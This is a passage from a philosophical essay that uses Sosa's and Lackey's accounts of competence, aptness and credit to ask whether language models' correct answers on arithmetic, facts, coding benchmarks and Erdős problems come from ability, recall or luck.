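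It matters more whether the rules together determine the right answer. The estimator gets some two-digit sums wrong because its rough total can be off by 5 or more. Suppose we improve it so that the rough total is never off by more than 4. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so any wrong answer with the right last digit is at least 6 away from the rough total, and the estimator always picks the true sum. It never carries a digit, but it would still be odd to deny that it has a competence to add two-digit numbers.

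BERT's word-matching shortcut, by contrast, works when the examples happen to suit it, but no refinement of it would determine who chased whom in a sentence, because it ignores word order.

Budding's test checks for a single mechanism behind a whole pattern of answers. A bag of heuristics falls between such a mechanism and a list of separate answers, because disabling one kind of rule harms performance on the class of problems it applies to, but not on all of arithmetic. We could say that the model has many small competences, each covering a class of problems, that overlap enough to make up a larger one. Sosa's definition allows this, because it doesn't require the basis of a competence to be simple.

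But some right answers from such a system will still involve luck. Nikankin and colleagues found that, on average, more rules applied to the problems Llama3-8B failed than to those it solved, but the rules gave the right answer slightly less support in total. If right and wrong answers differ by such small margins, the model probably gets some sums right only narrowly, and a slightly different balance among the rules would have produced another number. A narrow success can still be apt, as a narrow hit in archery can, provided the rules favour the right answer because of the numbers in the problem. If the rules leave two answers tied and something unrelated to the sum breaks the tie, the success is partly luck.

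### Recalling a fact and guessing it

Facts need a different test because there is no calculation to look for. Saynova and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can complete a factual statement correctly, which are exact recall, heuristics and guesswork. Suppose a model correctly answers that a certain composer was born in Italy. It may have stored that fact about the composer, it may answer "Italy" for anyone with an Italian-sounding name, or it may produce a country that is common in such sentences, whoever the composer is.

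The answer manifests knowledge of the composer's birthplace, or whatever corresponds to such knowledge in a model, only in the first case. In the second, it manifests a competence to connect names with countries, which is real and often useful but would produce the same answer for a composer born in Buenos Aires to Italian parents. In the third, the answer is right by luck, even if the odds were good.

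In experiments that Budding discusses, Meng and colleagues found evidence that a network stores facts. They disrupted the network's activity so that it no longer placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris, then restored the activity bit by bit until the right answer returned. This suggested that certain middle layers were important. Next, they edited the network to place the tower in Berlin. The change carried over to other wordings, and the edited network wrote that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower.

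The result suggests that one stored association guides many answers, which recall requires, because a separate memory for every sentence about the Eiffel Tower couldn't explain it. Budding calls evidence of this kind convincing but preliminary. The experiment also shows that the mechanism retrieves what it has stored, whether true or false. The edited network answered "Berlin" by the same process that had produced "Paris". Its competence to recall truths about the tower therefore depended on how it acquired what it stored, and so partly on the people who wrote the training text.

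A simpler check is to remove an essential part of the question and see whether the model still gets it right. If it names the right country without being told which composer we mean, it didn't need to recall anything about him. According to *Defining Knowledge*, Biran and colleagues kept only the questions that the model couldn't answer from incomplete input. Fierro and her colleagues consider this a step towards testing for intellectual virtue, but think ruling out every guess would require looking more closely inside the model. They also cite work by Yadkori and colleagues suggesting that researchers can tell recall from guessing in some models.

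The filter can also discard answers that were apt. A student who would have guessed "Paris" anyway may still know that the Eiffel Tower is there. Similarly, if a model answers correctly from an incomplete question, a guess would have been enough, but the model may not have guessed when it had the whole question. Discarding such cases is sensible in an experiment that needs clear examples, but it doesn't show that the model lacked knowledge in them.

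### Two-step questions and shortcuts

A model might complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by combining two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. But it might also reach "Austin" directly, because Dallas and Austin often occur together in text.

Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They identified groups of units they labelled "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin", and settled on these groups before measuring the effects of intervening on them. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, activity in the "Texas" group fell and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group that makes the model name a capital, it completed the sentence with something else.

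They then suppressed the "Texas" group and activated units for California, which they had found with a matching question about Oakland. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but the model answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on a direct link between Dallas and Austin, this swap shouldn't have changed the answer to California's capital. This is the same kind of evidence as the calculator's answer changing from 95 to 96.

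The swap doesn't show how much the shortcut contributes when nobody intervenes. The researchers suppressed units by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activity, a stronger change than any ordinary question is likely to cause. So the two-step route can override the shortcut under those conditions, but the shortcut might still contribute a good deal to the answer to the original question. As with the two people pushing the car, both may deserve credit. Because of the two-step route, the answer would also have been right for a city that rarely appears alongside its state's capital.

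Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. They describe their examples as successes and as a biased sample. The Dallas case therefore shows that a language model can combine two facts internally to reach an answer, but not how often it reaches correct answers this way.

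### Right actions with wrong explanations

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) uses Sosa's distinction to argue that many of a language model's successes are not apt. Chacón Sartori gave Claude Opus 4.5 two kinds of technical task, and repeated them with GPT-5.2 as a check. In the first, the model had to speed up programs by choosing among 12 changes, most of them hints to the compiler, the software that turns code into machine instructions. In the second, it had to improve the training of a small image classifier by choosing among 24 changes to the settings. Each time, the model gave a diagnosis of the problem, chose a change and was given the result.

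| Task | Actions that improved the result | Explanations that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Improving the classifier's training | 60% | 90% |

Chacón Sartori bases his claim about luck mainly on the first row. For one program, the model recommended a change to reduce cache misses, which are delays when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program got faster, but the rate of cache misses barely changed. He concludes that the model's output was accurate but not apt, because the change worked through a different mechanism from the one the model gave.

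This doesn't follow from Sosa's account, because a performer can have a competence without being able to explain it. Chacón Sartori makes the same point about master craftsmen, who know where to strike but can't say why. He also writes that the model's "actions succeed because priors encode genuine heuristics." If the model has learned from its training text which hints tend to speed up which programs, its good choices come from a competence to choose hints, and only its explanations are inapt. To show that the choices were lucky, one would have to rule out such a competence, and the experiment didn't examine or intervene on the model's inner workings.

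The numbers also have problems. The best speed-up in the cache example was 1.27 percent, which is very small even with 20 runs of each configuration. He doesn't compare the 72 percent with the success rate of hints chosen at random. In a separate test of how much past feedback to show the model, its actions succeeded only 20 to 33 percent of the time on average, which is hard to reconcile with the headline figure. The measure of explanations is also indirect, since an explanation can be right even if the available measurements don't detect it. He allows for an error of 10 to 15 percentage points from such causes.

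The experiment does support a more modest claim, that a model's stated reasons are poor evidence of why it succeeded. When he let the models reason for longer, the rate of mismatches between action and explanation fell from 50 to 20 percent, but their results didn't improve. Like Claude's story about carrying the 1, this suggests that a model's account of its method can change or be wrong without much effect on how well the method works.

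A follow-up could test for aptness without examining the model's internals. Researchers could alter a program so that a hint that used to speed it up now slows it down, but the program looks much the same. If the model changes its recommendation, its choice depends on something that affects speed. If it keeps recommending the hint because similar programs usually benefit, it has a cruder competence, which still explains its successes on typical programs.

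### From small models to large ones

The network that adds modulo 113 had one layer and one task, and it went through the same training set thousands of times. Nanda and colleagues note that larger models use more mechanisms to solve harder tasks, and that their own analysis took a lot of manual work. Their study therefore doesn't explain how a chatbot adds. It does show that ordinary training can replace memorised answers with a general method, which refutes the claim that neural networks can only memorise.

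Some findings have held up in larger models. Kantamneni and Tegmark found circular representations of numbers in models with 6 to 8 billion parameters trained on general text. Nikankin and colleagues got similar results from their knock-outs in models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. But the bag of heuristics developed differently from the small network's method. In Pythia, the heuristics already explained most of the correct arithmetic at the earliest stage the researchers examined, and they built up gradually from there, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier mechanism.

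The models in both studies treat a number such as 226 as a single token. Nikankin and colleagues point out that the methods people use depend on separating the digits, so a model that reads one digit at a time might add differently.

None of these studies traces the inner workings of a leading model from 2026, and such a model may not add 36 and 59 as Claude 3.5 Haiku did. Newer models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, so part of the process is in text that anyone can read and alter. If a model writes "carry the 1" while adding, we can change the 1 to a 0 and let it continue. If its answer drops from 95 to 85, it is using the written carry. If it still answers 95, it has either detected the error or reached the answer some other way, and we would need to examine its internal computation to find out which.

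## What performance on unseen problems shows

We can also test a model without looking inside it, by giving it problems whose answers it can't have stored. If it keeps succeeding, a general competence explains its success better than recall does.

### Ruling out recall

The memoriser has a table of 810 sums and guesses the rest, so on 20 pairs outside its table we should expect it to get about 0.1 right on average. The column adder gets all 20 right. The estimator is right for 75 percent of pairs, so it has about a 0.3 percent chance of getting 20 random pairs right. A perfect score is therefore strong evidence of something like column addition, even if we know nothing about the mechanism.

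The same systems show how the inference can go wrong. A memoriser that ignores the order of the numbers can get 59 + 36 right from its entry for 36 + 59, so a problem that looks new may not be. If every number in the test ends in 0, 1 or 2, the estimator gets a perfect score, because its rough total is never off by more than 4. If the answer key wrongly gives 104 as the sum of 35 and 59, the estimator's answer counts as right and the column adder's as wrong. Someone who published only the memoriser's 41 or so lucky guesses could make it look able to add.

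Even a fair test may show only that some of a system's success goes beyond recall. A stronger result may show that the system has a competence that is reliable over a stated range, such as all sums of two-digit numbers. But to call a particular answer apt, we also need to know that the competence explains why that answer is correct.

### Leaked problems and faulty tests

By June 2024, the top models scored over 95 percent on GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 grade-school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Because the problems were on the internet, models might have learned the answers in training, which researchers call *contamination*.

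To find out how much it mattered, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems of the same kind without help from language models. In one, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each, and the model has to work out the share price at which he makes $24. The researchers designed the new set, GSM1k, to match the old one in difficulty. People asked to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.83 percent of the time, barely above the 20 percent expected by chance. Another group solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones in 15 minutes.

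Some models, including most of those in the Phi and Mistral families, did up to 8 percent worse on the new problems. The leading models did about equally well on both sets. Their developers might have kept GSM8k out of the training text more carefully, but Zhang and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no sign of a drop, and the company seems unlikely to have protected only that one from contamination. Even Phi-2, a small model whose score fell by 6 percent, solved over half of the new problems. So recall doesn't explain all of its success, although its published score made it look more reliable than it was.

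Contamination also wasn't the only cause of the gaps. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was a modest 0.36, and one model with a large gap gave that text a fairly low probability. Developers can fit a model to a test without training on its questions, for example by training on similar data or by keeping whichever version scores best. The model may then have a real competence, but a narrower one than its score suggests.

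These results date from the middle of 2024, and grade-school problems are now too easy to show differences between the leading models. The same difficulties have since appeared in harder tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, mostly bugs, from 12 open-source Python projects. A model has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that o3, an OpenAI model, had failed to solve consistently. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). Some tests rejected correct fixes because they required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for. A model that failed only those 82 problems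 would score 83.6 percent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent, so a model's remaining failures were weak evidence of how competent it was.

Some of the successes were also doubtful. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce original fixes or details of the problem descriptions. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve. The tests for one required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that Django, the project involved, might have added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

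That success came from competence rather than luck, as it would have for a programmer who remembered Django's release notes. But the competence was partly recall of Django's history and partly skill at writing software, so the success is poor evidence of how the model would do on a project it had never seen. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI has since searched that benchmark for flaws too.

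### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

A new problem of a familiar type rules out recall of its answer, but a model may still depend on a procedure that works only under familiar conditions. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested for this by changing the rules of 11 tasks. One task was to add two-digit numbers in bases other than 10. Addition in base 9 uses the method taught in schools, except that you carry when a column reaches nine instead of ten, so 36 + 58 makes 105 instead of 94.

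GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, got these percentages right when they told it to think step by step:

| Base | No worked examples | 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

To check whether the model had ignored the instruction about the base, the researchers asked it which number comes after a given one. In base 9 it was right 90 percent of the time. A chess task gave an even clearer result. GPT-4 could tell legal four-move openings from illegal ones with 87.8 percent accuracy. When Wu and colleagues swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops, its accuracy fell to 53.6 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, even though it correctly stated the pieces' new starting squares every time.

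Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general ability but also relied on narrow procedures that didn't transfer to new conditions. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) likewise treats the results as evidence that models can't apply what they know to a new kind of task.

This doesn't show that GPT-4 was reciting its answers in base 10. The column adder always carries at ten, so it would fail at base 9 too, yet its answer to 36 + 59 still manifests a competence to add in base 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that some models represent numbers on circles that repeat every ten numbers, and a mechanism like that would be poorly suited to base 9. Even 38.6 percent is far more than guessing would achieve. The altered tasks are therefore better evidence of how far a competence extends than of whether it exists.

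Putting 16 worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's base 9 score by about 50 points, so much of its trouble with base 9 may have been poor shape. But the examples may also have taught it part of the method. Wu and colleagues also admit that base 9 may be a little harder for anyone, because its sums have more digits on average.

No one seems to have published a rerun of these tasks on the leading models of 2026, but related tests from 2025 suggest that the weakness outlasted GPT-4. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), two models trained to reason at length, o4-mini and QwQ-32B, were nearly perfect at predicting what a program would do after a specified change. They got less than half right when they first had to infer hidden facts from what the program had already done. *Semantic Deception* (2025) reports that o3 answered 9,496 to a disguised version of 34,825 + 6,071. The correct answer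 is 40,896, but this is a single example. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

### Facts that work in one direction

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can answer both "Who was Valentina Tereshkova?" and "Who was the first woman in space?" In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that language models often can't answer both. They trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. The largest version named the person correctly 96.7 percent of the time when given the description first, as in the training sentences, but gave the correct description only 0.1 percent of the time when given the name.

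The same pattern appeared when the training sentences put the name first. When then given the description, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name. Paraphrasing the training sentences didn't help, and neither did training the model on other facts in both orders.

GPT-4 had a similar difficulty with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time, even with ten tries at each question. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him as her son. This evidence is less certain because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained.

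Berglund and colleagues suggest a cause. When a network learns to predict "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" after "Tom Cruise's mother is", training may add information about her to the network's representation of him. That step doesn't require the network to predict him from her. The problem disappears when the sentence is in the prompt, where a model can easily infer "B is A" from "A is B". So the models had the competence to reverse a statement but didn't apply it to facts stored in their parameters.

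A competence to recall can therefore be much narrower than we would assume from a correct answer. The model's answer about Tom Cruise's mother may still be apt, because a stored association reliably produces it. But the model fails Budding's test, because no single mechanism produces everything that follows from the fact. A state that lets the model name Cruise's mother but not her son is also a weaker candidate for a belief about two people than one that would answer either question. Berglund and colleagues point out that Meng's method of editing facts, which was used to change where a model located the Eiffel Tower, also works in only one direction. People have a milder version of the problem, since most of us are slower at reciting the alphabet backwards, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human case as extreme as GPT-3's.

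The reversal curse depends on how developers train a model. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, answered about 80 percent of one set of reversed questions correctly, while Llama answered none. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by also training models on text with the word order reversed but names kept intact.

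But a model that answers both questions may have two separate pieces of knowledge rather than one. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two remedies and looked at what the networks had stored. The remedies worked only if training made the network predict each name from the other. Even then, the networks seemed to store the two directions as separate entries, as if someone had added 59 + 36 to the memoriser's table alongside 36 + 59. Because the answers were correct in both directions, the separate storage was visible only in the networks' inner workings.

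### Unpublished and unsolved problems

The strongest evidence that models can do more than recall now comes from mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems that the research institute Epoch AI keeps mostly private, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of the 48 private problems (13 percent), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed that the new model had scored 98 percent and that the tier was now too easy to measure further progress.

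OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems, with their solutions. If OpenAI's models had learned those solutions, they should do better on the 28 than on the 20 that Epoch AI withholds. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 percent of the others. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it doesn't support the idea that the model had memorised solutions. The comparison doesn't cover Astra.

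The answer keys were less dependable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that in June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the tier's 50 problems and removed 7 more. Scores from before and after that revision aren't strictly comparable, though faulty problems couldn't account for a rise from 13 to 98 percent. Models also submit only a final answer, not a proof. Like a mathematician, a model could work out a few small cases, notice a pattern and guess correctly that it continues. Such an answer manifests skill at spotting patterns, but not an ability to prove the result.

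Open problems with machine-checked proofs avoid both weaknesses. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of the hundreds of unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and tested five AI systems on them, with one attempt and a budget of $300 per problem. A system had to prove or disprove each conjecture in *Lean*, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68.

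According to Epoch AI, people or AI systems have since solved 17 of the problems. None of the models it has tested has a published knowledge cutoff later than June 2026, and all 17 solutions came after that. So Astra almost certainly didn't learn its two proofs in training.

The "almost" is there because a problem can look open when it isn't. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the solutions were already in published papers. GPT-5 had therefore shown skill at finding papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, had marked them as open because he didn't know of any solution.

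Bloom picked problems that were difficult as well as interesting, so the 3 percent success rate doesn't measure a model's reliability at mathematics in general. An archer who hits 2 targets out of 68 at an extreme distance may rarely miss at fifty metres. Similarly, Astra's 98 percent on Tier 4 describes its reliability only on problems like those, and is no reason to expect the same reliability on open conjectures or in another subject. Epoch AI's *AI in math* notes that Astra leads on mathematics tests but trails Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

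### Hundreds of proofs at once

Results on a fixed set of problems include the failures, which company announcements often leave out. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten new results. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success.

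On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. This time it said how many problems it had tried. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 and published the results it considered significant. We can't divide 372 by 4,000 to get a success rate, because a group may contain several results, some results are only partial solutions, and OpenAI left out the less significant results. OpenAI also didn't publish its prompts, so others can't repeat the test.

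Many of the proofs come with Lean versions, but far from all do. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative's statement that about half of the results were released without full verification. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports. OpenAI found these errors itself, and independent mathematicians had barely begun to check the remaining papers.

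A Lean proof shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. Readers may also learn little from the proof. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) mentions a senior mathematician who found one of the papers so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. That is a reasonable complaint about the paper, but it isn't evidence that the proof is wrong or that the model didn't find it through ability.

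If even a modest share of the results survive scrutiny, recall can't explain them all, because nobody had published the proofs. Whether the model drew on other people's ideas affects how to share the credit. Selective publication doesn't weaken this conclusion much. Anyone can guess whether a conjecture is true and be right half the time, but a proof that takes 50 steps, with ten options at each, would come up by chance once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. Selective publication does hide how often the model fails, and so how reliable it is.

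### From a good record to a particular answer

A model may solve many new problems through competence and still get a particular one right by luck. Suppose a test has 1,000 new multiple-choice questions with four options each. A model has a method that gives the right answer to 600 of them, and it guesses on the other 400. It will get about 700 right, far more than chance would produce, and none of them from memory. But about 100 of those answers will be lucky guesses, so if we know only the score, any given correct answer has about a one-in-seven chance of being a guess.

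A correct answer is more likely to come from competence when guessing is harder. If the questions had no options and a guess succeeded only once in 100 tries, the model would get about 604 right, only 4 of them by luck. So reliable success on questions that are hard to guess makes it very likely that a particular correct answer came from competence. That may be enough for everyday purposes, but any one answer may still be an exception. The calculator with the worn chip could have had a perfect record on new sums until it overheated and displayed 95 by accident.

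A competent model can also reach a right answer without using the competence that the test measured. GPT-5.2 can fix bugs in unfamiliar code, but that ability doesn't explain why it added "edit_only". Similarly, a model that can add any two numbers may recall the answer to 36 + 59 from its training text. The answer is then apt as recall, and the model's success with new sums is irrelevant to it.

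One of OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts could be a real case of accuracy without aptness. If its theorem turns out to be true, the model's claim was correct, but not because of the model's argument, which contains a sign error. At most, the claim manifests a good sense of which conjectures are likely to be true. Mathematicians value that skill but don't accept it in place of a proof.

Astra's two Erdős proofs are the reverse case, in which the overall record is poor but the successes are very hard to attribute to luck. A model that solves 3 percent of a set of problems isn't reliable on that set, which would matter more to Sosa than to Turri. But we can describe the competence more broadly, as an ability to construct proofs, which succeeds often on easier problems and rarely on these. Whoever is right about reliability, each proof is much better evidence of ability than a typical pass on SWE-bench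 Verified, where scores were around 80 percent. This is because a computer checked each proof's steps and nobody is known to have written either proof before.

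## Whether the credit belongs to the model or to the authors of its training text

Morris gets off a train in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees how to get to the Sears Tower. She happens to have lived in the city all her life, and she correctly tells him that the tower is two blocks east of the station. He believes her without hesitation. In *Knowledge and credit*, Lackey (2008) argues that Morris now knows where the tower is but doesn't deserve credit for being right, because the passer-by's knowledge of Chicago explains why he is right. If Lackey is correct, the credit thesis is false.

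A language model owes almost every fact it has stored to other people, but not all of its answers are stored facts. Suppose we ask a model when the mathematician Ada Lovelace was born, and it replies "10 December 1815", a date given on many web pages. We then ask it for 48,207,316 + 7,594,885, and it replies 55,802,201, a sum that (let's assume) nobody has ever printed. Finally, it proves a conjecture that nobody had proved before, as GPT-6 Astra did with two Erdős problems. The people who wrote the training text seem to deserve most of the credit for the birth date, but it is less clear how much they deserve for the sum and the proof.

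### Inherited or told

Lackey also has a counterexample without a passer-by. In an earlier paper, *Why we don't deserve credit for everything we know* (2007), she considers the possibility that a creature has innate knowledge because of how its species evolved. Natural selection, which isn't an agent, would then best explain why the creature was right, so nobody would deserve the credit. Lackey claims only that a theory of knowledge shouldn't rule out innate knowledge, not that it exists.

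In *Two problems of easy credit*, Riggs (2008) thinks he doesn't have to deny that innate knowledge is possible, though he says he could. Even an innate belief must come from some part of the believer's cognitive system. If that part is good enough to provide knowledge, it belongs to the believer, and so does the success. He thinks Lackey is looking for something to praise, when knowledge requires only that the success be attributable to the knower.

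Training partly resembles both of Lackey's cases. Like natural selection, it shapes a system before the system answers anything, and nobody designs the details of the result. The people who wrote the training text, like the passer-by, found things out and put them into words. But Morris could already understand English and judge strangers before anyone told him about the tower. A network starts with random parameters, so it gets both its information and whatever ability it has to take that information in from the same text.

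We can separate the two kinds of dependence on the training text by asking what would have happened if the authors had written something else. If every page had said that Lovelace was born in 1816, the model would say 1816. It gets the date right because people kept records and copied them correctly, so its answer is close to testimony. But if the model has a mechanism for addition, no author had to get this particular sum right for the model to get it right. The mechanism exists because many people added other numbers correctly, but it resembles an innate endowment more than something the model was told. Some networks, for example, represent numbers on circles, though none of those people told them to.

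Riggs's reply therefore works better for the sum than for the birth date. Lackey reports that Sosa distinguishes explaining why someone *has* a belief from explaining why the belief is *correct*. The model's recall explains why it says 1815 but not why 1815 is correct, because the model would have recalled a false date just as smoothly if it had learned one. After researchers edited a network's stored location for the Eiffel Tower, it gave the false location in the same way. An adding mechanism explains both why the model says 55,802,201 and why that is correct.

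### How much a listener has to do

Riggs also doubts that Morris knows where the tower is. He thinks picking a random stranger and believing whatever they say is "terrible epistemic practice". Suppose someone mistakes Morris for a local a minute later and asks him the way. Riggs expects a reasonable person to answer that somebody just told him it was two blocks east, and perhaps to add that he doesn't know if that's right. Morris can walk east without believing what he heard, since he has to go in some direction.

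In Riggs's view, we usually do more than this when we learn from other people. We notice if the speaker hesitates, and we compare what they say with what we already believe. Even when nothing looks wrong, we would have noticed if something had. He compares this to choosing a melon by its skin. If the signs you go by are good, they help explain why you got a good melon, not just why you bought one.

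Greco gave a similar answer in 2007. He accepted that Morris knows, but said that this requires Morris to be a reliable receiver of testimony, who can tell good sources from bad ones. Lackey replies that this could mean two things. It could mean that Morris can tell a sober adult from a drunk one. She agrees that he needs to, but says this doesn't explain why he has a true belief about the tower's exact location. It could also mean that he can tell an honest, well-informed adult from a convincing liar, which hardly anyone can do. You couldn't tell if the woman beside you on a plane were lying about being called Amanda, and a student new to American history couldn't tell if the teacher had most of the dates of the wars slightly wrong. So this stricter standard would rule out much of what we ordinarily take ourselves to know.

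Lackey seems to be right about names and history lessons. But even if she is also right about Morris, the dispute matters for language models, because both sides require listeners to exercise some ability. Lackey says that if Morris would have believed the passer-by even when she placed the Sears Tower in France, he wouldn't know where it is. Pretraining has no obvious counterpart to the ability to reject such testimony, since a page that puts the tower in France shifts the parameters just as a true one would.

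One page that misplaces the tower has very little effect, though, and thousands of other pages place it correctly, so the finished network will probably place it correctly too. But the error may have been filtered out only because the correct pages outnumber it, in which case a popular error would easily get through.

### Selecting sources or averaging them

A model that averages its sources reproduces the majority claim, while one that selects among them gives more weight to the reliable ones. Suppose three websites give Lovelace's birth year as 1816 and one archive gives it as 1815. The websites are right about such dates 60 percent of the time, and the archive 90 percent. Suppose also that no other year is possible, that the two years were equally likely before the sources were consulted, and that the sources' errors are independent.

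A system that copies the proportions in the text will say 1816 three times out of four. A system that weighs the sources by their reliability will calculate the odds in favour of 1815 as

(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)³ ≈ 2.67

which is a probability of about 73 percent. If it also notices that the websites copied from each other, so that they count as only one source, the odds rise to 6 to 1 and the probability to about 86 percent. Both systems depend entirely on other people for the date. But the second system's competence at judging sources helps explain why its answer is *correct*, as a good eye for melons helps explain a good melon.

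Pretraining encourages half of this skill. To predict text well, a network has to predict 1815 on the archive's pages and 1816 on the websites, so it benefits from telling the two apart. But pretraining doesn't reward it for preferring the archive, and so alone gives it no reason to answer as the archive would when a question doesn't indicate which kind of page to resemble. Later training could supply the preference, either through raters who look things up or through questions with checked answers.

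Researchers could test whether a model can tell careful sources from careless ones. They could first train it on facts from which it could learn which sources are careful, then on invented people whose birth years differ between a few careful sources and many careless ones. If the model gave the careful sources' dates when asked plainly, it would be a reliable receiver in something like Greco's sense. If it gave the popular dates, it would be more like a listener who believes whatever he hears most often. The birth date of someone as famous as Lovelace can't settle this, because the careful sources and the popular ones agree.

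### Partial credit and the team

Sosa accepts that Morris contributes little but argues that this is enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gives Morris partial credit and attributes most of the success to a "socially seated competence" that belongs collectively to the people in the chain of testimony. He compares this to American football, where a quarterback's good pass scores a touchdown only if somebody catches it, so the touchdown manifests the team's competence more fully than the quarterback's.

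Lackey doesn't think Morris has earned even partial credit. She compares him to a quarterback who knows not to throw to the other team or into the crowd, but has no idea that the player who catches the ball is in a good position. She also asks why most of the credit should go to society and not just to the passer-by. If Morris had asked someone who always confuses the Sears Tower with the John Hancock building, the social competence would have been the same, but he would have ended up with a false belief.

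The second objection seems weaker than the first. A good team can lose the ball because one player slips, but this doesn't show that the team's successes belong to that player alone. Similarly, Chicago's residents are good at giving directions as a group, even if one of them is confused.

If Sosa is right, a model that recites Lovelace's birthday earns a small share of the credit. The rest goes to whoever recorded the date, the biographers and editors who passed it on, and the developers who chose the training text. For the sum, the model's share is much larger, because nobody else produced the answer. Its share for the proof is somewhere in between, since the proof probably relies on theorems and techniques from published papers, but none of those papers combines them in this way.

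It may be a mistake to divide credit for a correct answer into percentages, with one share for the model and another for the people who wrote its training text. Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio call the idea behind such divisions the *Cake Theory*. It treats responsibility for a success as a cake of fixed size, so a larger slice for other people leaves less for you. They point out that this assumes a common unit for measuring different contributions, which philosophers of science have good reasons to doubt. For example, a cook and an oven both contribute to a loaf, but nobody can say that the oven did 40 percent of it.

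They also give a counterexample, in which Aino is in Tokyo for the first time and has promised to meet a friend at Shibuya station at noon. She can't make sense of the metro maps, so over 90 minutes she asks more than ten people for help, and she arrives on time. They say she deserves as much credit for keeping her promise as if she had found the way alone with a map. Riggs makes a similar point with an example in which a river carries a child to the exact spot where he is standing. He only has to lift her out, but he has still saved her. He says that to be responsible for an outcome, you simply have to do *enough*.

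These examples are convincing, but they depend on what the credit is for. Aino deserves credit for getting to Shibuya. The credit for knowing the Tokyo metro belongs to the people who helped her, and her success doesn't reduce it. In the same way, a model could deserve full credit for producing the right date when asked, while the authors deserve full credit for recording it. There may be two successes here, rather than the single success whose credit the Cake Theory divides.

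For the proof, this way of counting favours the model. A mathematician gets credit for her theorem even though she uses a lemma from someone else's paper and learned her methods from teachers and textbooks. If learning from other people's writing cancelled her credit, no one with a formal education would get credit for their work. The model has learned from far more writing than she has, but that doesn't reduce what it achieves with what it learned.

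### Whether authors and a model can act together

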